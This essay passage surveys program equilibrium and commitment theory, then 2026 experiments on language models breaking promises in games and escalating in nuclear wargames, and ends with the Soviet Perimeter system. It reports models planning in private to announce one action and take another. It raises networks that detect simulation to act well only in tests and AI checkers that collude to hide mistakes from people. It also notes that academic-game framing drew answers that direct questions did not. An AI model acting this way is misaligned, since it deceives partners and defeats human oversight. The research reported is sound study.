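Löb's theorem concerns what a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. If, for a given statement, the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove that conditional for every statement. Doing so would amount to proving its own reliability, and Kurt Gödel had shown that such a system cannot prove even its own consistency.

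Let the statement be "both programs give". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose the statement has a proof.
2. Bill's program will then find a proof that Rose's program gives, so it will give. Rose's program will give for the same reason.
3. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. This follows from the text of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself. Both programs find the proof, and both give.

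Nothing in the logic favours giving over keeping. As Oesterheld explains in the interview, if two programs each keep when they find a proof that the other will keep, and give otherwise, both will keep. The programmer has to make the program search for a proof of the outcome he wants.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. An unlimited search for a proof might never end, but Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that the argument still works if the programs consider only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since put the theory of these limited searches into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in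 Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

FairBot also gives to a program that gives to everybody, although it would get 1 instead of 2/3 by keeping. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can also prove that the other program would keep when matched with a program that always keeps. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it keeps when it meets a program that gives to everybody, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

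### Cooperating after a simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the other program and found a simple way to stop the endless loop. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, his program gives without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of being the last. The chain stops after about 19 simulations on average, when one program gives without simulating the other. The program that was simulating it copies this move, and so on back up the chain, so both programs give. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Bill and Rose meet only once, so the simulations take the place of repeated meetings.

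A cheat can gain a little from the 5 per cent chance that Rose's program gives outright. If Bill's program always keeps, he can expect 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/3, or about 0.37, much less than the 2/3 he would get from a program that gives. If the probability of giving outright is e, a cheat can expect 1/3 + 2e/3, so he gains nothing by cheating as long as e is at most one half. Lowering e protects Rose better but takes more computing. At 1 per cent, the average chain has 99 simulations.

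In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022), he proved that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other, so their owners needn't agree on a method. PrudentBot joins them if it tolerates the simulating program's small chance of giving to a cheat. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others. The table shows what each program does, with e at 5 per cent:

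| Program | Meets a reworded copy of itself | Meets one that always gives | Meets one that always keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| FairBot | gives | gives | keeps |
| PrudentBot | gives | keeps | keeps |
| Simulation | gives | gives | keeps 95% of the time |

Simulation gets harder with more than two players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, each of those simulates two more, and the number of simulations grows too fast for the 5 per cent chance to stop it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that without a shared list, simulation can't support every outcome that exact copying can.

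### Unequal deals and early threats

Readable code makes lopsided deals possible as well as even swaps. In an example from Filan's interview, one player always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. If Rose is the one who always gives, she gets 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and Bill gets 0.8. If she submits any other program, Bill's program keeps and she gets at most 1/3, so she has no reason to change. If Bill gave only 50 per cent of the time, she would do equally well by refusing. Two programs that always keep are also in equilibrium.

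Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind. Some set of programs supports an outcome as an equilibrium whenever the players' strategies can produce that outcome and it gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold them to. If one player submits a different program, the other players' programs respond with whatever hurts that player most. Readable code can therefore keep players to an agreement, but it doesn't settle which agreement Bill and Rose should choose, and they may disagree about that as sharply as they would have about the caps.

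The punishments are threats, and a program carries out a threat even when its owner would lose by it. The defender in the earlier game of attack and retaliation can therefore use a program to commit to retaliating. If it submits that program first, the attacker's best reply is a program that holds off, and the defender gets 2 and the attacker 1. But if the attacker first submits a program that attacks whatever the defender's code contains, the defender does best with a program that gives way, and the payoffs are reversed. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. If both rush to submit these programs without reading the other's, one program attacks, the other retaliates, and both sides get 0.

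In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences can get caught in races of this kind, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. He defines such agents as disregarding the past, including whether someone created their current options out of malice. They therefore give in to an attacker that has already committed itself, so attackers can gain by threatening them early.

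An agent might protect itself from being influenced by an early threat by refusing to read the other side's code until it had settled its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) made this argument about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small clash between two commitments from growing into a disaster. An agent that won't read the other program also can't make its cooperation depend on what that program contains. A compulsory waiting period, during which either side could withdraw its commitment, would leave time to notice a clash, but each side might then refuse to withdraw in the hope that the other would.

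### The code shown and the code that runs

All of these results assume that Bill acts through the program that Rose's program reads. In Tennenholtz's setting, both players give their programs to a shared computer, which compares and runs them. Tennenholtz adds that this computer need not have the authority to carry out the acts that the programs select. Bill could therefore show a fair program and run a different one, or let the fair program run and then ignore its output. Either way, if Rose's program gives, he gets 1 instead of 2/3.

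Bill's promise to run the code he has shown is thus also an unenforced commitment, and he has the same temptation to break it as he has to break his promise to swap caps. Suppose Rose thinks the code is genuine with probability t. Giving is then worth 2t/3 to her and keeping is worth 1/3, so she should give only if t is above one half. But if Bill is a straightforward maximizer and can switch programs without detection, he will, so she should put t close to zero.

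A trustworthy operator of the shared computer would solve the problem by acting as a third party that enforces the deal. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts as another possible application. These programs run on a public network of computers, so it is hard for any one owner to replace them after the other side has agreed. They work well for digital money that the network controls, but they can't make Bill hand over a cap. Inspectors of weapons software face the same difficulty, with much more at stake.

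Owners may also have good reasons to keep their code secret. Oesterheld gives the example of firms that trade shares by computer, where one side's gain is largely the other's loss and a rival could use the code to beat them.

### When the program is a neural network

A neural network is a program too, but very little of its behaviour is visible in its code. The code mostly specifies how to combine the input with the network's weights, which training has adjusted. A reader can see every weight and still not know whether the network will give or keep. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do, so FairBot would usually find no proof and would keep.

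Comparing two copies still works, since two sets of weights either match or don't. Simulation also works, because Rose's program can run Bill's network without understanding it. This is a strong practical argument for Oesterheld's method. But Rose needs a faithful copy of the network, and the network must not be able to distinguish a simulation from the real exchange. In the construction by Cooper and colleagues, a program cannot detect that it is being simulated. A network that could detect this might give caps in tests and keep them in the real exchange. Bill could also retrain the network after Rose had copied it.

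Agents may not have full access to each other's code. Oesterheld and others explored one alternative in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), where agents cooperate with others that are similar enough to themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests this idea on language models. Before the game, it tells each model that both players have answered the same test questions, and that their answers show the other's decision-making to be, for example, 80 per cent similar to its own. It also tells each model that the other is trying to maximize its own points. It finds that such similarity signals can induce cooperation.

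Duclaux and colleagues treat the amount of access as something a designer can adjust. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which program it might be facing, instead of the other program's code. These probabilities could come from querying a model without seeing its weights, or from knowing which company made it. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and simulated evolution also selected for more of it. They see this partly as a danger, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other's work, and systems that can predict each other well may cooperate in hiding their mistakes from people.

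### Language models as readers and writers of code

Before language models could program well, people wrote their own programs for tournaments, with discouraging results. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored that code and played at random, as Glass reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Many programs in a later tournament only checked whether the other program contained a particular word. Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained the words these programs looked for and defected anyway.

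Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated, and checked the answer by running the strategy. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after they removed the comments and the strategies' telltale names, and 84 per cent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

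If the errors fell equally on cooperative and uncooperative programs, 88 per cent accuracy would mean that the model classified cooperators as cooperative about seven times as often as it did cheats. That ratio is far better than the one the strangers achieved after talking for half an hour, and newer models can probably read code better. But the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to fool a language model, and the test covered only one partner, which was very friendly. A program could pass the test and still exploit somebody whose code showed a weakness.

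In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents running on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten cycles, the programs played ten rounds of a base game, and the agents then saw each other's code and rewrote their own. Every pairing was run ten times. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The base game was either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. When one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points.

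The agents told to deceive wrote programs designed to mislead, but they gained only moderately from the honest agents. The first versions of the programs examined the opponent's code much more than later versions did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could prevail, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximized their score took over.

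These results are encouraging about the ability to read code but provide little evidence about unenforced commitments. Each pair played many rounds and kept rewriting its programs, so the prospect of retaliation may be enough to explain the cooperation, even without readable code.

Glass used short documents in ordinary English as strategies instead of code. In his game, one player has 60 units and, after seeing the other's strategy, either splits them equally or takes them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and decides what the first player's requires. Glass paired every strategy with every other in both roles, and also with itself. He assumed that extra money matters less to a player who already has some, so receiving half benefits one player about five times as much as giving it up hurts the other.

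Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, won against eight others. A strategy that shares only with cooperators that refuse to subsidise cheats, much as Koons recommended, finished close behind. A strategy that always took everything finished last, because only the one that always shared would share with it. The always-sharing strategy finished second to last. These rankings depend on which strategies Glass entered and how little he had them give up when they shared.

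When Mirror played a copy of itself, it faced the same circularity as two FairBots, since both sharing and taking would have fitted its rule. The language model chose to share, without anything like Löb's theorem to determine the answer. This kind of judgement can handle rewording that would make an exact-copy program fail, but Glass notes that it sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy as hostile. His tournament also had a neutral judge that applied every strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

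## Language models that announce one action and choose another

Language models increasingly negotiate and make decisions for their owners, and they mostly deal with each other in ordinary language. A model that makes a promise in a message hasn't shown anyone its code, and it can then choose differently. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and bind nobody. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often models do what they said they would.

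### Announcements in one-off games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model played six one-off games in groups of three to five. Three of the games offered two options: whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the group was splitting the bill, whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group go, and whether to volunteer for a job that somebody has to do. In the other three, the model picked a number from 0 to 5: how many fish to take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many, how many tokens to give to a common pot, and how much effort to put into a project whose reward depends on whoever does least.

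The restaurant game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for several people who split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner 5 points more enjoyment than a cheap one and adds 6 points to the bill. With five diners, whoever orders it pays only 1.2 of those 6 points and so gains 3.8, whatever the others order. If all five reason this way, each ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 they would each have had if all had ordered the cheap dish.

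Each model read its own public announcement and those of the others, then chose an action in private, with no penalty for deviating. On average, models deviated from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by their effect on the model and on the group, assuming that everyone else did what they had announced. The last column gives how often models deviated in each way when the game allowed it:

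| Kind of deviation | Model's own payoff | Group's outcome | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | no worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | no better | 19.3% |

A model that announced it would go to an overcrowded bar and then stayed home made a win-win deviation, which hardly anyone would call a betrayal. Selfish deviations, the kind that resembles Bill keeping both caps, were about half as common. Some of the sabotage may have been gambling. For example, a model that backs out of volunteering when nobody else has offered does badly if the others keep their word, but it may have hoped that one of them would volunteer after all.

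The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models write them, and covered every possibility so that all nine models would have the same incentives to deviate. This makes the average deviation rate of 56.6 per cent hard to interpret. A player that ignored its announcement would still match it by accident half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. Across the six games, it would deviate in two thirds of scenarios on average, which is GPT-5-mini's rate at all three group sizes. The average for all nine models is somewhat lower, so as a whole they stuck to their announcements a little more often than if they had ignored them.

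The common-pot game is more informative because every profitable deviation in it hurts the group. Giving nothing is always best for the individual, and a player that always gave nothing would deviate from five sixths of the possible announcements. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen3 model all deviated at almost exactly that rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated in a little under half of these scenarios, and the smaller Qwen3 model deviated in none.

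That last result may reflect weak reasoning, which can look like perfect honesty in this kind of test. In the effort game, the same model missed nearly every chance to help itself without hurting anyone. It often stuck to an announced effort that was too low or too high when changing it would have left it better off. It may have repeated the announced number because it hadn't worked out anything better.

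Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the explanations that models gave for 20,428 deviations from their announced actions, on a scale from ignoring the announcement to reasoning explicitly about getting away with breaking it. Most models usually scored low, so the researchers concluded that the usual failure is more like pursuing payoff without reflection than deliberate deceit. The evidence for this is thin, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model might not mention a promise it had considered.

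They argue that models which break announcements assigned to them would probably break their own too. But a person might feel bound by his own words and not by words somebody else attributed to him. A model that writes its own announcement can also announce the action it is going to take.

### Plans made in private

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues 2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it meant to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose an action in private. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

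When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Crowded bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Common pot | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Shared effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. In the first round, before it had seen any results, Claude broke every announcement it made in the restaurant and common-pot games but none in the effort game.

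In about four in five of the breaches in the table, the agent had already written in its private plan that it would announce one action and take another. The share was above 90 per cent in the games where breaches were most common. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where only 4.5 per cent of breaches were planned. In that game it usually announced the action it planned to take, then chose a different one after receiving the others' announcements. The written plans may not reflect everything that produced the choices, and the agents saw their plans again just before choosing, which may have made them more likely to follow through.

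A broken announcement may be a poor guide to whether agents acted selfishly or how well they did. GPT-5.2's and Llama's agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the restaurant game. GPT-5.2's agents ordered expensive dishes every time and received payoffs of 2 each. Llama's agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, and received almost 3 each, although they trusted one another no more than GPT-5.2's agents did.

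Greater honesty didn't always bring cooperation either. Claude's agents at first announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. By the second round nearly all of them truthfully announced the expensive dish, but their payoff stayed at 2 each. In the common-pot game, Claude's agents became more honest and more generous, and their average payoff rose from 5 to about 6.1, compared with 7.5 under full cooperation. GPT-5.2's agents became just as honest in that game but ended up giving almost nothing.

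Claude's perfect record in the effort game is less impressive than it looks, because its agents had no incentive to break their word. They all gave full effort in every round, and when the other four do that, an agent that gives less is worse off, so a straightforward maximizer would have kept the same promise.

### Taking announcements at their word

In mixed groups, Llama tended to act as if the other agents would do what they announced, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did not rely on these announcements. When four agents announced that they would order cheap dishes, a lone Llama agent ordered a cheap dish too, and the other four then ordered expensive ones.

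A lone Llama agent that announced first got 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it got 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, because it had then heard every other agent's announcement and believed the false ones. The gap lasted for all ten rounds. A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents got almost 6.

The pattern had exceptions. Two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents got more than the GPT-5.2 agents did, and in most of the other games the mismatch mattered less. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together in the restaurant, neither exploited the other. Both ordered expensive dishes from the start, and by the fourth round both announced this truthfully. They came to believe each other's announcements, and their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed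 at 2.

A constrained maximizer has to judge her partners well, but Llama seems to have relied on statements that any partner could make, sincerely or not. A farmer who helps any neighbour who promises to return the favour will likewise lose out wherever promises are easy to fake.

Non-binding messages can still help models cooperate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play ten-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. The models were versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 with seven to nine billion weights. They switched actions between rounds 64 per cent of the time without messages and 19 per cent with them. With messages, they also settled on the cooperative action more often and earned more. Part of the improvement came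 from steadying two models that otherwise switched on more than nine rounds in ten, whatever the game rewarded. The players didn't know how many rounds remained, so they may also have cooperated for the sake of later rounds.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied promises that the models made themselves in a twenty-round common-pot game for five agents. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its explicit promises, roughly ten times the rate of any other model. All the models' rates were far lower than those in the games above, partly because a contribution counted as a breach only if it missed the promised amount by a wide margin.

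Grok gave something to the pot in only 16 per cent of its turns without a manager, and in all of them when a manager could punish and reward the players. But only the groups with a manager could talk, so this increase doesn't show that Grok was simply maximizing its payoff in response to a penalty. In a separate comparison with no manager, talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent. Most of what Seyedin and colleagues credit to enforcement may therefore have come from unenforced talk. Qwen gave more often under a manager but still made promises it didn't keep.

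### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender through conventional fighting and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. The opponent saw the signal and the action together on the following turn, so a signal couldn't deter anything on the turn it was made and mattered only for the sender's reputation.

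Signals matched actions about 70 per cent of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched in nearly three quarters of cases and Gemini in half. The results by level of escalation are for Claude alone:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched the signal | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to nuclear alerts and posturing) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (up to the first tactical nuclear strikes) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
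| High (from wider nuclear use up to all-out war) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude was therefore reliable when little was at stake but not when nuclear weapons came into play. At the higher levels it almost never bluffed. It did what it had signalled or something worse, so opponents could believe its threats but not its signals of restraint. Kavka worried about a different problem, in which nation N had to fear that its enemy would take its threat for a bluff. Claude's opponents could see a record of its behaviour and still didn't adjust.

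GPT-5.2 earned a different reputation. In games with no deadline, it signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and it lost all four against the other models. Opponents treated its signals as credible and pushed harder. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight games, sometimes by escalating sharply at the end against a rival that had stopped treating it as a threat. In one such game, it signalled a serious escalation, did much less, and on the next turn chose a broad campaign of nuclear strikes. The game's random accidents then turned those strikes into all-out war.

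Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a model made a move at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Payne concludes from the three games in which a model played against itself that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. The two Claudes believed each other's signals, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Payne thinks each side was confident enough about the other to escalate quickly. This could happen in principle, because in the earlier game of attack and retaliation, a believable threat keeps the peace only if the other side would rather hold off than fight. Two players who each believe that the other will strike may both want to strike first.

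Three games can't establish this, however, and the other two suggest the opposite. The two GPT-5.2s also found each other credible, and they played the full forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Geminis, who didn't trust each other, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. The content of a player's promises seems to have mattered more than their credibility, since Claude credibly promised escalation and GPT-5.2 credibly promised restraint.

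The rules of the game also favoured aggression. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that preferred peace to territory would have lost under these rules even if it reasoned well. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so some of the bravado may have come from the role. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to give statistical confidence in every finding, and that the effects of the deadlines are hard to separate from those of the scenarios that contained them.

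### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that simple changes to a model's instructions and settings could make it much less aggressive. In their wargame, the small model Mistral-7B ran all eight countries and chose their actions over fourteen simulated days. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score with the original instructions was 6.37.

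| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowering the randomness of its answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking it to think about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to think about de-escalation added fewer than fifty words to instructions of about 1,800, and nuclear actions disappeared from the ten runs that used it. Escalation still rose over the fourteen days, but ended about 40 per cent lower than without the request.

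This is good evidence that a model's aggression in a wargame isn't fixed, but it doesn't refute Payne. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model in a different game, and they didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. Opponents might have exploited a calmer country's restraint, as they did with GPT-5.2. A model can deter attacks only if its opponents believe it will retaliate, and telling it to look for ways to de-escalate could make them doubt that.

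Later tests also found that models' answers depend on the details of the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, written so that any nuclear-armed country could be the state involved. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), and nearly all of these recommended a threat rather than use. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the state was North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

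When Jensen and colleagues put each question to the same model five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. An opponent who knew all of such a model's past answers would still be unsure of the next one. Schelling advised leaving as little as possible to judgment when carrying out a threat, and a model with these settings leaves a good deal to chance. Lowering the randomness would help only if an opponent knew that the owner had done so.

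*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a game where only one side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when the experimenter asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine played when the question was framed as a move in an academic game.

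### Reasoning or incapacity

Under the standard theory, a player in a one-off game with no penalty should ignore what it announced and choose the action with the highest payoff. Shi and colleagues also instructed each model, in both sets of games, to maximize its payout. A model that ordered the expensive dish understood the game and followed its instructions, so the broken announcements don't show that language models can't keep promises. GPT-5-mini, which deviated exactly as often as a player that ignored its announcements would, was probably reasoning better than the small Qwen3 model that kept them.

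*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the idea that reasoning leads to defection, this time in an experiment that didn't tell the models what to aim for. Groups of seven agents played a common-pot game in which they could join an institution that punished free-riders. The older models Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o gave on average about 19 and 14 of their 20 tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini, trained to reason at length before answering, gave about 5. But o3-mini gave more when it had more room to reason, and its average rose from about 9 to 13. More reasoning may help a model see both what it gains by keeping its tokens and what the group gains when members contribute.

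The results don't refute Gauthier either. A constrained maximizer would cooperate only if she expected the others to, and these agents often had only strangers' words to go on, so she too might have ordered the expensive dish. A better test would copy the retiring farmer's situation, with a partner who has already helped and no further dealings to come. In the one-off games by Shi and colleagues, everyone acted at once, so no model could repay help it had already received. In their repeated games, a model could repay cooperation from earlier rounds, but it could also have a selfish reason to do so if it expected more rounds. Vanberg found that people tend to keep promises they have made themselves even when nobody can punish them.

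Any such test would need many versions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open models through classic experiments with small changes in presentation. Swapping the order of two listed actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most layout changes had little effect, but changing what a model was told about its role or situation altered its behaviour about half the time. Bin Tareaf concludes that experiments on groups of model agents support only exploratory claims. The newest models in the promise and crisis experiments above are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and their developers have since released stronger models that may behave differently.

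A model can also fail to keep a promise when it has nothing to gain by breaking it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they cannot do, such as an assistant that promises to send a reminder but has no way to send messages. Gauthier's theory doesn't solve this problem, because a disposition to keep one's word doesn't supply a missing ability. The other party should therefore check what the system can do before considering whether it is honest.

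*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested another kind of failure in simulated workplace chats. Normally only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even a bystander, whereas Schelling's seller had to pay to release the buyer from his bet. Giving the agent a rule about who may release it, and a record of who had done so, corrected much of this behavior.

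## Nuclear launch systems that act without a human decision

The Soviet Union built a system, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, that could order a nuclear launch after the country's leaders were dead. Soviet planners feared that American missiles fired from submarines near the coast would arrive within minutes and kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation.

### How Perimeter worked

According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the system went through four steps:

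1. In a crisis, officials switched it on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they found any, the system tried to contact the political and military leaders.
4. If nobody answered, the authority to launch passed to officers in an underground bunker.

If the line to the leaders was still open and there were no more explosions for a while, probably fifteen minutes to an hour, the system shut down, since someone was presumably alive to give the order. Otherwise, the officers could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles that the Soviets fired forty minutes apart. The launches looked like an ordinary test until Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified them as an exercise of the secret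 system.

Blair described the launch as automatic, but people who worked on the system disagree about whether it was. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) collects interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers, conducted for the Pentagon. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set the system off and that nobody had to push a button. But Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the trigger, said in 1993 that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's own advice and that it "was never realized". Andrian Danilevich, a general who had advised the General Staff on strategy, also said that the military had dropped the idea because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

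These accounts are mostly consistent if the Soviets put the rockets into service but left out the automatic trigger, which would also explain the officers in the bunker. Korobushin's statement is still hard to explain, because he was in a position to know. The number of officers is also uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mentions a single man with a launch button, while other accounts mention three.

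If the officers were there, Perimeter moved the launch decision to them, which put them in much the same position as a British submarine commander with a letter of last resort.

### A deterrent that nobody knew about

Schelling pointed out that a commitment device works only if the other side knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the public learned of it only from Blair's article, nearly two years after the country dissolved. When a journalist described the system years later to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News.

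An American president who had never heard of Perimeter could not have been deterred by it. For the kind of leader MacIntosh describes, who wants to minimize harm, such a secret system looks like the worst choice, because it makes retaliation more likely without making an attack less likely.

Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter, said it let Soviet leaders wait before deciding whether to retaliate. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Soviet satellites could detect a missile attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not treat it as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Sending the order to the launch sites took 13 seconds. The leaders therefore had a little over ten minutes to decide, and if they waited too long and the attack was real, they might never be able to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, they could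 wait to see whether anything exploded. The system could serve this purpose in secret, because only the Soviet leaders had to trust it.

Soviet officials repeatedly said in public that they would answer even one American nuclear weapon with their full force. Danilevich later admitted that this was propaganda and that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. A machine that the Americans knew about might have made the threat more believable. Russia has since become more open about Perimeter. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that the system was operational, and former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in 2025 during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

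### What a machine adds to a threat

In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. The computer would set off the bombs if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that Kahn meant this as a criticism of the prevailing view of nuclear war, in which any attack would lead at once to total destruction. The machine would still make the threat of retaliation credible, because a computer carries out its instructions even when there is nothing left to gain.

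A government might want such a machine because it fears being unable to retaliate, or fears that nobody will believe it is willing to. Perimeter was mainly a response to the first fear, and so is the proposal by the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that the United States build its own dead hand. They argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave a president too little time to respond. But a country could protect its ability to retaliate without automation, by keeping some of its missiles where no first strike can reach them. Danilevich thought that Soviet submarines and mobile launchers had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, because a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage.

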